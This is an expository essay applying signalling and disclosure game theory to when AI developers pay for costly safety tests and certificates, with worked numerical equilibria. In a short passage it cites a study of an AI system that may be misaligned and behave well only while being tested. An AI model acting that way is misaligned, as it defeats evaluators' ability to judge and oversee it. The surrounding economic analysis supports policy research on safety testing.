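# Who should pay for expensive AI safety tests: signalling models with costly verification and certification

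## Background: how an expensive safety test can carry information

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour before release, and a thorough test can cost millions of dollars. The results matter to regulators who may block the release, customers deciding whether to buy, and the public, who will bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. They all know far less about the model than the developer does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers have more and earlier information about their models than regulators have, and that some of this information is tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on even where the law requires sharing.

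Suppose a developer has a finished model and can buy an expensive test from an outside laboratory, which issues a certificate if the model passes. If no certificate appears, an outsider cannot tell whether the model failed or the developer never ordered the test. Whether the developer pays for the test depends partly on what it expects the outsider to conclude from a missing certificate.

Economists study questions like this with signalling games. One player, the sender, wants to be believed; here that is usually the developer. The other, the receiver, has to act on whatever evidence turns up. The hidden fact between them is the sender's type, in this case whether the model is safe or unsafe to release. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives the standard order of moves: chance fixes the type, the sender observes it and chooses a message, and the receiver sees the message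 but not the type and chooses an action. (A real developer may not know its own model's type before testing, which changes the answer a good deal.)

The receiver starts with a prior p, the probability that the model is safe as judged before any test, and revises it after seeing whether the model has a certificate. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, neither player can gain by acting differently, given what the other does and what the receiver believes. The receiver's beliefs must also follow from the sender's actual behaviour by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Bayes' rule does not determine what the receiver should believe after a message that no sender ever sends. The receiver still needs some belief in case one arrives, and the freedom to choose it is one reason these games often have several equilibria.

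What a buyer or regulator can infer from a missing certificate depends on which other models lack one. Suppose p = 0.6, so that 60 models in 100 are safe. If every safe model has a certificate and no unsafe one does, a model without a certificate must be unsafe. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If nobody tests, the types pool, and the probability that a model without a certificate is safe stays at 0.6. If half of the safe models and none of the unsafe ones have certificates, 30 safe and 40 unsafe models are left without one, and the probability falls to 30/70, or about 0.43.

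### Three ways to be believed

The developer could simply announce that its model is safe, but this would not raise anyone's confidence. The announcement costs nothing, and a developer profits from being believed even if its model is unsafe, so developers with unsafe models would make the same announcement if it worked. Such costless messages are called cheap talk. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises the general result, which Crawford and Sobel gave in 1982, that messages carry less information as the interests of sender and receiver move apart, and eventually carry none.

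In 1973, Michael Spence described how a costly signal can reveal quality, using education as his example. Some workers produce 1 and others 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with an education level of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would gain 1 in wages by reaching y*, so they don't try if y* is above 1. The more productive workers get the same gain at a cost of y*/2, so they reach y* if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if the education teaches them nothing. The signal is credible because it costs the less productive workers more. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the same logic to AI agents that advertise their abilities to callers: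 honest and dishonest providers separate exactly when keeping up an exaggerated claim costs more than it earns.

Verifiable evidence can carry information even when the test costs the same for developers with safe and unsafe models. A developer cannot forge a certificate from a competent and honest laboratory, and if the test is accurate, a developer with an unsafe model cannot get one at any price.

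An expensive safety test belongs mainly under this last heading. It is informative because its result depends on the model, not because it is expensive. A developer that publicly burned ten million dollars would show that it had the money, and perhaps that it expected to earn more than that from the release, but it would show little about the model. A cheaper test that was just as hard for an unsafe model to pass would be just as informative, and more developers would buy it. Spence's signal, by contrast, stops being informative if the requirement falls below 1, because everybody then meets it.

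This distinction affects who should pay. A Spence signal stops working if an outsider covers its cost for everyone. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) derives a similar result for certificates that providers back with a financial pledge: insurance without monitoring spreads the cost of failure evenly over competent and incompetent providers, and no certificate can separate the two types once their costs are equal. By contrast, an outsider can pay for a test without making the result less believable, as long as the tester stays honest.

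*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) distinguishes less sharply between costly signals and unfakeable ones. The paper covers any sign by which developers show that their work benefits society, from ethics principles to independent audits, and treats costliness and unfakeability as two ways of viewing the same function. For example, a gazelle's high leap in front of a predator is hard for an unfit gazelle to fake, and it also uses energy. Treating the two properties together seems right for the question of whether honest signals can survive among dishonest ones, but it is less helpful when someone other than the developer might pay for the test.

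In AI policy the phrase "costly signal" usually refers to intentions. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, define costly signals in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to make good on them. They use four mechanisms that Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, set out for international relations:

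- tying hands, such as a public commitment to test models;
- sunk costs, such as large investments in testing facilities;
- installment costs, which fall due later, such as sustained verification of AI systems;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover through later conduct, such as investment in more interpretable models.

In Quek's experiments, all four signalling mechanisms improved credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models each mechanism as a game in which one state tries to convince another that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. This framework fits a promise to test well, but a test result is evidence about a particular model, so analysing it requires the theory of disclosure.

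### Why free evidence comes out, and why a price stops it

That theory starts with *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), which argues that a seller who cannot lie also cannot hide a poor product by saying nothing. Grossman credits Paul Milgrom with a game-theoretic version of the same argument. In Grossman's example, a box can hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent, but cannot lie. A buyer who hears nothing should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three".

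A proof needs only three quality levels. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 15, 20 or 40 to the buyer, and the seller can prove its value for free.

1. If all sellers stay silent, the buyer pays the average, 25. The seller with the best product shows its proof and gets 40.
2. Silence now means 15 or 20, so the buyer pays 17.5. The middle seller does better by showing its proof and getting 20.
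3. Only the worst seller is left. Silence is worth 15, exactly what disclosure would bring.

Sellers of different quality cannot all stay silent for long. The buyer would pay each of them the group's average value, so the seller with the highest value would gain by disclosing its quality. Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't require competition or past experience with the seller, since Grossman's buyers deal with a monopolist only once. If it held for AI models, a law against false safety claims would be enough, and disclosure wouldn't need to be mandatory.

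The result plainly doesn't hold in full. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) observes that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks, under-report limitations and safety risks, and choose what goes into their model cards, the summaries published alongside a model. The proof assumes that buyers know the seller has the evidence. If they are unsure, a seller with unfavourable evidence can pass for one with none. The proof also assumes that disclosure is free.

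Now suppose the proof costs 10. The best seller still buys it, because 40 − 10 = 30 is more than the 25 it would get if every seller stayed silent. Buyers then offer silent sellers 17.5, as before. The middle seller would get only 20 − 10 = 10 by paying for proof, which is less than 17.5 and even less than the 15 it would get from a buyer who assumed the worst. So it stays silent, and the process stops after one step. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has the middle product or the worst one. With a continuous range of qualities, the same reasoning gives a cutoff above which sellers pay for proof and below which they don't.

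Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that disclosure never changes the average price in models of this kind. In the example, the buyer pays 25 on average without the proof and (40 + 17.5 + 17.5)/3 = 25 with it. The best seller gains at the other sellers' expense, and the 10 spent on proof is a loss to sellers as a group, who would rather commit in advance never to disclose. The spending can still be worthwhile for society if somebody acts on the information, for instance by keeping an unsafe model off the market. A developer's reason to buy a test therefore differs from the public's reason to want one, and the two may not be equally strong.

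### The few models written for AI safety

Most of this theory comes from work on product quality and company accounts, and similar models of AI safety testing are scarce. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published model in which a developer decides whether to pay for a safety certificate and a receiver draws conclusions from its absence.

The closest model is probably in Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, which solves for the perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a game in which a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its model has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. A warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it is also evidence to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from that, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical illustration,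 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of the others. A larger reward for reporting leads to more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. If the reward is large enough, the warnings raise the risk of an accident. Subsidising disclosure could therefore increase that risk. This concern applies only partly to safety certificates, because a certificate need not reveal how capable a model is.

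Other papers study different players or a different question. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models an evaluator facing an AI system that may be misaligned and may behave well only while under test. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), providers submit even bad models to a regulator's statistical test whenever the expected reward covers the cost. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) is closer to the question of testing before release, but does not include signalling. In its model, the developer is more optimistic about harm to third parties than society is, and the regulator cannot observe the developer's expectations. Taxes on harm then fail to produce the best outcome. The regulator does better by either approving the AI model or requiring a trial of a set size before deciding on full release.

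### Which cost, and whose

In Smith's account, the cost of disclosure can represent the expense of producing the information, the expense of verifying it, or the loss from what competitors learn from it. Ding's reporting cost covers independent validation, the removal of sensitive details, and coordination. For a safety test, it helps to separate three expenses because different people pay them at different times.

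Running the test takes staff, computing power and weeks of delay, all before the developer knows the result. Certification means paying a third party to confirm the result in a form that the developer cannot fake. A developer that has already tested in private can skip certification if the result is bad. Inspection is the receiver's own check of the model, which the receiver can carry out even if the developer has offered nothing. Economists study when such checks are worthwhile under the name of costly state verification. Grossman warns that some evidence is easy to hand over but hard to understand. In one example, a doctor could explain a contribution to ulcer research only by giving the patient about four years of medical school.

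Here, c is the developer's fixed cost of obtaining certified evidence, including the test, the certificate and the delay, and k is an outsider's fixed cost of inspecting the model directly. The other quantities are easier to follow with numbers, so the example below uses invented ones, with money in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is safe, before any test | 0.6 (0.9 for a trusted developer) |
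| V | Developer's gain from release | 50 |
| c | Developer's cost of certified evidence | 10 |
| G | Social benefit of releasing a safe model, V included | 100 |
| H | Net social harm of releasing an unsafe model | 400 |
| b | Lowest chance of safety at which release is justified | 0.8 |

The last figure follows from the two above it. Society's average net benefit from releasing a model that is safe with probability p is pG − (1 − p)H, which is zero or more when p is at least H/(G + H) = 400/500 = 0.8. If the model is released untested, society loses 100 on average when p is 0.6 and gains 50 when p is 0.9.

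The way the developer earns its 50 depends on the receiver. In the market version, the receivers are customers, and the developer earns V times their belief that the model is safe. In the approval version, the receiver is a regulator that allows release only if its belief is at least b, so the developer earns either all of V or nothing. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval regime for the most advanced AI models, partly because needing approval gives developers a reason to share what they know about safety.

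If nobody tests, the ordinary developer earns 30 in the market version and nothing in the approval version, while the trusted one earns 45 and 50. Once some developers buy certificates, these figures no longer hold for the rest, because customers and regulators will infer something from a missing certificate. How much they infer depends on which developers pay the 10.

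## Finding the cost at which a developer that knows its risk will pay

In the simplest version of the game, a developer already knows whether its model is safe, perhaps from its own internal tests, and an outside laboratory offers a test that makes no mistakes. The test costs the developer c and gives a certificate only to safe models, and to all of them. A developer with an unsafe model (the unsafe developer) would waste its money on the test, so it never orders one. The remaining question is whether the safe developer pays.

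Let s be the receiver's belief that a model without a certificate is safe. In the market version, the safe developer earns V − c with a certificate and sV without one, so it is willing to pay when

c ≤ (1 − s)V.

The right-hand side is how much a certificate adds to the developer's earnings. If customers assume that every uncertified model is unsafe, a certificate adds the full 50. If they still give such a model a 60% chance of being safe, it adds only 20. But s depends on how many safe developers pay, which in turn depends on s.

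### When customers decide

Suppose customers expect every safe developer to buy the test, and every safe developer does. Then only unsafe models lack a certificate, so s = 0, and a safe developer that skipped the test would earn nothing. It is better off buying the test at any cost up to V, which is 50.

Now suppose that no developer buys the test. A missing certificate then carries no information, so s stays at the prior of 0.6 and an untested developer earns 30. A safe developer would earn 20 more with a certificate, so it won't buy the test if the cost is at least (1 − p)V = 20.

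All safe developers buy the test if it costs less than 20, and none do if it costs more than 50. Between those costs, both outcomes are equilibria. At the example's cost of 10, the ordinary developer tests. At a cost of 30, it tests only if customers expect safe developers to test.

There is also a mixed equilibrium at a cost of 30, in which some safe developers test and others don't. Both choices must then pay equally well. A certificate leaves the developer with 50 − 30 = 20, so an uncertified model must also bring in 20, which means that s has to be 0.4. Out of 100 models, 40 are unsafe, so about 27 safe ones must be left without a certificate (27/67 is roughly 0.4). The other 33 of the 60 safe models have one, or about 56%. If there is only one developer, 56% is the probability that it tests when its model is safe. For other values, the share is

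1 − (1 − p)(V − c)/(pc).

Oddly, this share rises with the cost of the test, from zero at 20 to 56% at 30 and 83% at 40. A more expensive certificate leaves the developer with less, so testing and not testing are equally profitable only if customers think worse of uncertified models, which requires more of the safe ones to have certificates. The balance is fragile, so the share is better understood as a tipping point between the other two outcomes than as a forecast. At a cost of 30, if slightly more than 56% of safe developers test, an uncertified model brings in less than 20, and the remaining safe developers want to test too. If slightly fewer do, those that test would save money by stopping.

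When a test costs 30, all developers would prefer that no one tests. Safe and unsafe developers then each earn 30, whereas if every safe developer tests, the safe ones earn 20 and the unsafe ones earn nothing. Smith proves a similar result for sellers whose quality varies continuously. If two equilibria exist, no seller is worse off in the one with less disclosure. Customers may prefer the outcome with tests, since without certificates they cannot avoid the unsafe models.

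Equal earnings also hurt developers who spent more to make their models safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that without credible audits, less cautious developers can make similar safety claims at lower expense, which is the start of adverse selection. Eventually, the average price might not cover a careful developer's costs. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, treated certification as an option for sellers in this position who would otherwise leave the market.

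### Why the usual refinements don't settle it

Economists often narrow down a set of equilibria by asking which beliefs would be reasonable after an unexpected message. Ding's game about safety warnings shows how this can work. If a laboratory gains little from publishing a warning, there is an equilibrium in which no laboratory publishes one. This equilibrium holds because the rival would believe that any warning came from an advanced laboratory and would speed up in response.

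The Intuitive Criterion doesn't rule this out, because it only excludes the belief that a message came from a sender who could not gain by it. Both advanced and less advanced laboratories could gain if the rival kept to its planned pace. Under a stricter test, Criterion D1, the rival attributes the message to the sender who would gain under the widest range of rival responses. That is the less advanced laboratory, because it loses less when the rival speeds up. A rival that believes this has no reason to speed up after a warning, so laboratories with low reporting costs start to publish.

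Neither criterion helps choose between the two outcomes when the safety certificate is perfect. Even if customers don't expect to see a certificate, they can conclude only that the model is safe, because unsafe models cannot get one. If all safe developers test, customers also expect some certificates to be missing, since unsafe developers never have one. The two outcomes differ in what customers correctly infer from a missing certificate, and the only way to find out which applies is to look at what customers and developers expect.

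One way to avoid the problem is to assume that the value of silence is fixed. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, do this in a study of Pokémon cards on eBay, where sellers can pay an independent company to grade a card. In their game, a card sold without a claim about its quality always fetches the average value, pV, however many other sellers use grading. A seller with a good card then considers paying only if V − c is at least pV, which gives the same boundary, c = (1 − p)V, and there is no range of costs with two outcomes.

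The boundary implies that certification should be more common for valuable items, because the fee is fixed and the gain grows with V. Consistent with this, sellers were more likely to use paid grading for expensive cards, though they used it in only 4% of 960,029 listings. Sellers with better reputations used it less and relied more on their own descriptions. Kido and Ohtsubo argue that a false description would damage a good reputation, so buyers have more reason to believe a reputable seller's description.

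The same effect could discourage AI developers from testing. Suppose a false safety claim would cost the developer 15 in future business. Under Kido and Ohtsubo's assumptions, customers would partly believe its unsupported claim, and a safe developer would earn 30 + 15 = 45 without a certificate. The certificate would add only 5, so the developer would not pay 10 for it. But reputation would probably deter false claims less here than on eBay, because a buyer can inspect a card when it arrives, whereas a dangerous flaw in an AI model may take a long time to show up.

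### When a regulator decides

In the approval version, the developer earns 50 if the regulator's belief reaches b = 0.8, and nothing otherwise. For the ordinary developer, with p = 0.6, the outcome is no longer uncertain. Unsafe models never have certificates, so an uncertified model has at most a 60% chance of being safe, and the regulator blocks it whatever other developers do. The safe developer earns nothing without a certificate, so it will pay up to 50 for the test. If the test costs more, nobody buys it and no model is released.

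The trusted developer, by contrast, starts with p = 0.9. If nobody tests, the regulator's belief stays at 0.9, which is high enough for release. The developer then earns the full 50 and would gain nothing from a certificate, so an equilibrium without testing exists at any positive test cost, however small.

Testing can also be an equilibrium for the trusted developer. If every safe developer tests, only unsafe models lack a certificate, so the regulator is right to block uncertified models, and a safe developer will pay up to 50 for a test to avoid being taken for an unsafe one. Of 100 models from trusted developers, 90 are safe. Once 50 of the safe models have certificates, 40 safe and 10 unsafe models remain uncertified. The safe share of uncertified models is then 0.8, the lowest at which the regulator will release them. If one more safe model were certified, the regulator would stop releasing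 uncertified models.

At exactly 0.8 the regulator is indifferent between releasing and blocking uncertified models, and there is another mixed equilibrium in which it releases some and blocks others. Safe developers are also indifferent between testing and not testing only if the chance of release without a certificate is 1 − c/V, or 80% when the test costs 10. If a subsidy halves the cost to 5, this chance rises to 90%, while the share of safe developers that test stays the same. Ding finds a similar pattern in the mixed equilibrium of the warning game, where a larger reward for reporting changes how often the rival speeds up but not the rival's beliefs about the laboratory.

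The table gives the cost ranges for each case, leaving out the mixed equilibria.

| Case | All safe developers test if c is | No developer tests if c is | Outcome at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, p = 0.6 | at most 50 | at least 20 | Testing |
| Market, p = 0.9 | at most 50 | at least 5 | Either |
| Approval, p = 0.6 | at most 50 | at least 50 | Testing |
| Approval, p = 0.9 | at most 50 | anything above zero | Either |

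In both versions, a good prior gives the developer less reason to test. This is partly reasonable, because there is less doubt to remove, but one in ten of the trusted developers' models is still unsafe.

### When safety is a matter of degree

Models don't divide neatly into safe and unsafe, and a developer may know that its own is somewhere in the middle. Suppose that quality x can be anything from 0 to 1, that the developer knows it, and that a certificate reveals it exactly. Customers pay in proportion to the quality they expect, so it is convenient to measure money as a fraction of V. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper on company disclosures, studied games of this kind. Developers above a cutoff x* buy the certificate, and those below it stay silent. A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so

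x* − c = E[x | x below x*].

The left side is what this developer keeps after paying for the certificate. The right side is the average quality of the silent developers, which is what customers will pay for an uncertified model.

If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average below the cutoff is x*/2, and the equation gives x* = 2c. The example's test costs 10 out of a possible 50, so c = 0.2 and the cutoff is 0.4. The best 60% of developers buy certificates, and the other 40% have an average quality of 0.2. A developer at the cutoff gets 0.2 whether or not it buys a certificate. Once c exceeds 0.5, or 25 in the example's money, nobody buys a certificate, because even a developer with a perfect model would keep less after paying for the test than the average price of 0.5 it would get without one.

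Smith's general condition for this is that the cost is at least the gap between the best quality and the average. The two-type threshold (1 − p)V follows the same rule, with a best quality of 1 and an average of p. But the evenly spread case has only one equilibrium. When the cutoff falls by 0.1, the price of an uncertified model falls by only 0.05, while the next developer's model is worse by 0.1, so certificates soon stop being worth the money. With two types, every safe developer gains equally from a certificate, so nothing slows certification once it starts. Smith notes that the cutoff is unique for log-concave distributions, which include the uniform and the normal. Multiple equilibria are more of a concern where models fall into distinct groups.

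A cheaper test here lowers the average quality of both certified and uncertified models, which could mislead a regulator because each model is as good as before. If c falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the share of developers with certificates rises from 60% to 80%. The average quality of certified models drops from 0.7 to 0.6, and that of uncertified models from 0.2 to 0.1. Both averages fall because the newly certified models were the best of the uncertified group and are now the worst of the certified group.

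Some evidence suggests that sellers behave roughly like this. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, observe that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones stay silent. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) reports that higher-quality sellers in its experiments were more likely to certify, though it notes that equilibria without a cutoff also exist. The cutoff itself is hard to observe. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, suggests looking instead at how often firms disclose, which an outsider can count.

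Verrecchia also discusses the assumption that managers try to raise today's share price even at the expense of future returns, which may be the most awkward assumption in this work on company accounts. The assumption is less of a problem for a developer selling an AI model, because customers' beliefs affect its revenue.

### When voluntary certification is excessive

As in the earlier example with three products, certificates don't change the average price, which stays at 0.5. The average of 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2) that developers spend on certificates is therefore a loss to them as a group, and also to society if customers buy the same models as before.

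Most developers are worse off when certificates are available. Without certificates, each would earn 0.5. A developer that pays 0.2 for a certificate ends up with more than 0.5 only if its quality is above 0.7, so only the top 30% gain. Developers with quality between 0.4 and 0.7 buy a certificate even though it leaves them with less than 0.5, because the better developers have left the uncertified group and staying in it would earn them only 0.2.

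Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal. In that analysis, the best policy is a government subsidy for sales *without* disclosure, and the results do not support making disclosure mandatory. Jovanovic also advised caution because the results seem to depend on special features, such as the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality.

The conclusion depends heavily on what buyers do with the information. Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, points out that in the classic analyses each customer buys one unit and all value it equally, so disclosure never changes how much they buy. Celik lets customers buy more when they expect higher quality. Disclosure is still excessive if all qualities are worth selling and equally likely, but it can be insufficient if some products are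 too poor to be worth buying or if buyers think low quality is especially likely. In both cases, a seller's silence can make customers buy much less, even when the product is good. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, find that with two competing sellers or a cartel, disclosure is excessive for buyers and sellers taken together but insufficient for buyers alone.

The approval version with p = 0.6 is close to Celik's first case, because even a safe model stays off the market without a certificate. A test that costs 70 would be worth buying in this version, since releasing a safe model brings society 100, but the developer would pay at most 50. Jovanovic's argument applies much better to a certificate that helps one developer win customers from another, when all their models would have sold anyway.

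### Mistakes in applying the thresholds

A missing certificate is proof of danger only if every safe developer tests. In the two-type market at a cost of 30, an uncertified model has a 60% chance of being safe if nobody tests, and a 40% chance in the mixed equilibrium. When quality varies by degree, silence can mean bad news, or good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost, as Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper.

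Developers can also have reasons for silence that these games leave out. Dranove and Jin note that high-quality sellers already at full capacity have little to gain from more customers, which they think explains why some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to accept report cards. An AI developer short of computing power could be in the same position. Dranove and Jin also cite the worry that a seller who discloses a good result now may have to disclose a worse one later. A developer might leave a safe model uncertified to avoid questions about the next one.

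A developer that knows its risk will pay for the test only if it costs no more than (1 − s)V, the gain over silence. Comparing the cost with V is another mistake, because it ignores what the developer can earn without the test. If a test costs 30 and opens up a market worth 50, a developer that can earn 30 without it would lose 10 by buying it. For the trusted developer in the market version, the gain over silence can be as small as 5, so it may not buy a test that costs a fifth of V. V is the right figure only when an uncertified model earns nothing, as for the ordinary developer seeking approval.

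c, V and p may not be enough to predict whether developers test, even with the correct gain. At a cost of 30, safe developers could all test in one industry and not test in another with identical figures, and a temporary subsidy could permanently move an industry from not testing to testing. Suppose nobody tests, and an outsider pays half the bill. The developer's cost falls to 15, which is below 20, so all safe developers start testing and customers learn to distrust uncertified models. When the subsidy ends, the cost returns to 30, but safe developers keep paying because they would now earn nothing without a certificate. The same subsidy might not affect the trusted developer seeking approval. It already earns 50 without a certificate and would earn no more with one, even if the test were free, so the regulator would have to stop approving its untested models to get it to test.

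## Finding the cost at which a developer that does not know its risk will pay

The thresholds so far apply to a developer that knows whether its model is safe. Suppose instead that the developer knows no more than anyone else. It puts the chance that the model is safe at p and can learn more only from the outside test, which still costs c and is always correct. Under hidden testing, the developer shows the certificate if the model passes. If the model fails, the developer can keep quiet, and outsiders can't tell it apart from a developer that never ordered a test.

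Let μ be the customers' belief that a model without a certificate is safe. In the market version, an untested developer earns μV. A developer that tests earns V with probability p and μV with probability 1 − p, and it pays c either way. Its gain from testing is therefore

pV + (1 − p)μV − c − μV = p(1 − μ)V − c.

The safe developer that knew its type was certain to pass, so its gain was (1 − s)V − c, where s was the same belief about uncertified models. The only new element here is the factor p, which appears because an uninformed developer also pays for tests that its model fails. With p = 0.6 and c = 10, it spends an average of 10/0.6, or about 16.7, for each certificate it gets.

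If customers expect every developer to test, they take a missing certificate to mean failure, so μ = 0 and the developer will pay up to pV = 30 for a test. If customers expect nobody to test, μ stays at 0.6, and a secret test is worth only p(1 − p)V = 12 to the developer. Every developer therefore tests when the cost is below 12, and none does when it is above 30. Between 12 and 30, both outcomes are equilibria. For the trusted developer, with p = 0.9, the thresholds are 4.5 and 45. The example's cost of 10 lies between them, so this developer might or might not test.

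A mixed equilibrium also exists between the thresholds, in which the share of developers that test is 1/p − (1 − p)V/c. At a cost of 20, this share is two-thirds. Of 100 models, 67 are tested and 40 of them pass, which leaves 60 without a certificate. Twenty of those 60 are safe, so μ is one-third, and the gain from a test is 0.6 × 2/3 × 50 = 20, which equals the cost. As before, this equilibrium is a tipping point between the other two outcomes.

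In *Disclosure of Product Quality under Imperfect Information*, Golding (1982) found the same pattern. Firms in the model don't know their own quality, which can lie anywhere in a range one unit wide, and they pay a single fixed price for a test. Everyone testing is a stable outcome at any cost below 1/2, and no one testing is stable at any cost above 1/8.

Developers as a group lose from being able to test in secret. At a cost of 10, each one expects to earn 30 − 10 = 20, instead of the 30 it would earn if nobody tested. They would all like to promise not to test, but customers would have no reason to believe them, because a developer whose promise was believed could secretly spend 10 on a test and gain 12. Golding concludes that when customers don't mind risk, testing of this kind is a social waste. Like Jovanovic's similar conclusion, this depends on customers buying the same products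 whether or not developers test.

### Why developers may avoid a visible test

Now suppose customers can see who has ordered a test, perhaps because laboratories publish their client lists. A developer can still withhold a bad result, but this no longer helps, because customers know it tested and has no certificate to show.

An untested developer earns pV = 30. Customers learn nothing from its decision not to test, because it knew nothing about the model that could have influenced that decision. A tested developer earns 50 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so it expects pV − c, which is 20 when the test costs 10. Testing always lowers expected earnings by c, so no developer buys a visible test at any positive cost. A seller may pay for a hidden test, however, as DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) also find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*.

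More openness about testing can therefore lead to less testing. A developer that tests in secret collects the reward if it passes, and if it fails, it loses only the cost of the test compared with never testing. If others can see that it took the test, it loses more than that cost when it fails.

But the result depends on how customers or regulators treat untested models. Let u be what a developer earns if everyone can see that it hasn't tested. A visible test is then worth pV − u to the developer. In the market version u equals pV, so the test is worth nothing. If some large customers refused to buy untested models and u fell to 12, the developer would pay up to 18.

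A regulator can reduce u to zero. When p = 0.6, the regulator blocks any model without a certificate, as before, so the developer earns 50 if it passes and nothing otherwise. It will therefore pay up to pV = 30 for the test, whether or not the regulator can see the test being run. The trusted developer, however, would refuse even a free test if it were visible, because the regulator approves its model when it is visibly untested, which earns the developer 50, and a visible test would give it a one in ten chance of losing that approval.

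| Case | All developers test if c is | No developer tests if c is | Outcome at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, p = 0.6, hidden | at most 30 | at least 12 | Testing |
| Market, p = 0.9, hidden | at most 45 | at least 4.5 | Either |
| Market, visible | never | anything above zero | No testing |
| Approval, p = 0.6, hidden or visible | at most 30 | at least 30 | Testing |
| Approval, p = 0.9, hidden | at most 45 | anything above zero | Either |
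| Approval, p = 0.9, visible | never | anything above zero | No testing |

A public register of safety tests could therefore discourage testing if customers kept treating untested models as average. Laws that require developers to publish every result have the same problem. A regulator that refuses untested models can have a register without discouraging testing.

### Evidence that costs more as it gets more precise

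So far the developer has had only one test to buy. In practice it may be able to choose how many weeks of expert probing to pay for, and more weeks should give a more precise answer. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) study a sender that chooses what evidence to gather, where more precise evidence costs more. The sender then decides whether to pay a third party a separate fee to certify what it found. If acquisition is visible, the receiver sees how the sender gathered its evidence even without a certificate, but if acquisition is hidden, the receiver learns this only through a certificate.

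Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the receiver always prefers hidden acquisition, for essentially the same reason as in the market version above. When the receiver can see the sender looking for evidence, the search cannot raise the receiver's belief on average, so the sender has no reason to pay for it.

They also show, more surprisingly, that if certification is free, the sender gathers no evidence, even when acquisition is hidden. Suppose a developer can certify any finding for free, including that it hasn't looked and still puts the chance of safety at 60%. It would rather certify this than have customers suspect it of hiding a failure. Developers with slightly worse findings then want to certify those too, and so on, until customers assume the worst of any developer that certifies nothing. Because no developer can then profit from hiding a bad finding, customers' average belief stays at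 60% whatever the developer does, and any money it spends on evidence is wasted.

A small fee can change this. A developer with nothing to report now has a reason to stay silent, since certifying its ignorance costs money. Customers then needn't assume the worst about a silent developer, so the developer can profit by gathering evidence in secret, certifying a good finding and hiding a bad one. Customers therefore prefer a strictly positive fee. If the developer simply had its evidence from the start, a fee could only keep some of it from customers. But if the fee exceeds what a good finding could add to the developer's earnings, the developer will certify nothing and so has no reason to gather evidence. It will also gather none if precise evidence is too expensive.

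Cheaper evidence doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. When learning is free, the game has several equilibria. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that as the cost of gathering evidence falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the equilibrium that is worst for both sides.

Some of these results disappear when the test has one fixed cost. Split c into t, the cost of running the test, and f, a certification fee that the developer pays only if the model passes. The gain from a hidden test is then

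p[(1 − μ)V − f] − t.

A higher fee always makes this smaller, so there is no reason to want one. Free certification doesn't stop testing either. If t is 6 and f is zero, a developer gains 12 − 6 = 6 from a secret test even when nobody else tests. The difference is that an untested developer has nothing to certify here, because the laboratory certifies only passes. If laboratories also gave out free proof that a developer had ordered no tests, hidden testing would in effect become visible, and the incentive would vanish here too. The outcome improves as t falls. Once t + pf is below 12, every developer tests and customers learn everything.

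Here too, customers never do worse when testing is hidden, and a high enough cost of either kind ends testing. The split between t and f also matters in practice because it changes the developer's expected cost. If 4 of the example's 10 is a fee due only on a pass, the expected cost is 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.4. A laboratory that shifts more of its price into the pass fee makes the test cheaper for a developer with doubts about its model, but it also gives itself a reason to pass more models.

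The fixed-cost model fits better when the developer buys a standard package of tests at a set price, while Whitmeyer and Zhang's fits better when it buys an open-ended investigation that it can stop when it likes.

### Choosing what not to find out

A developer that controls its own testing can also decide what to leave unexamined. Escudé (2023), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, studies a sender who can learn about a yes-or-no question freely and in secret, but can prove only some of what it finds. If the sender can prove at least some news better than the prior, the receiver ends up knowing everything the sender knows. Hiding a finding doesn't help, because the receiver interprets every message in the way least favourable to the sender. The sender can still influence the receiver by choosing what not to learn.

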